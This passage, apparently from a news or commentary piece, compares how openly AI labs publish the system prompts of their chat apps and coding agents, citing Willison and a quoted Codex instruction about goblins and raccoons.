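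Anthropic still discloses more about its chat app than most of its rivals do about theirs. In April 2026 Willison described it as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts for its chat products, though xAI has also put Grok prompts on GitHub. OpenAI discloses more than Anthropic about its coding agent. Anthropic does not publish the prompt for Claude Code, but OpenAI's Codex is open source, so Willison could quote its instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they were relevant.
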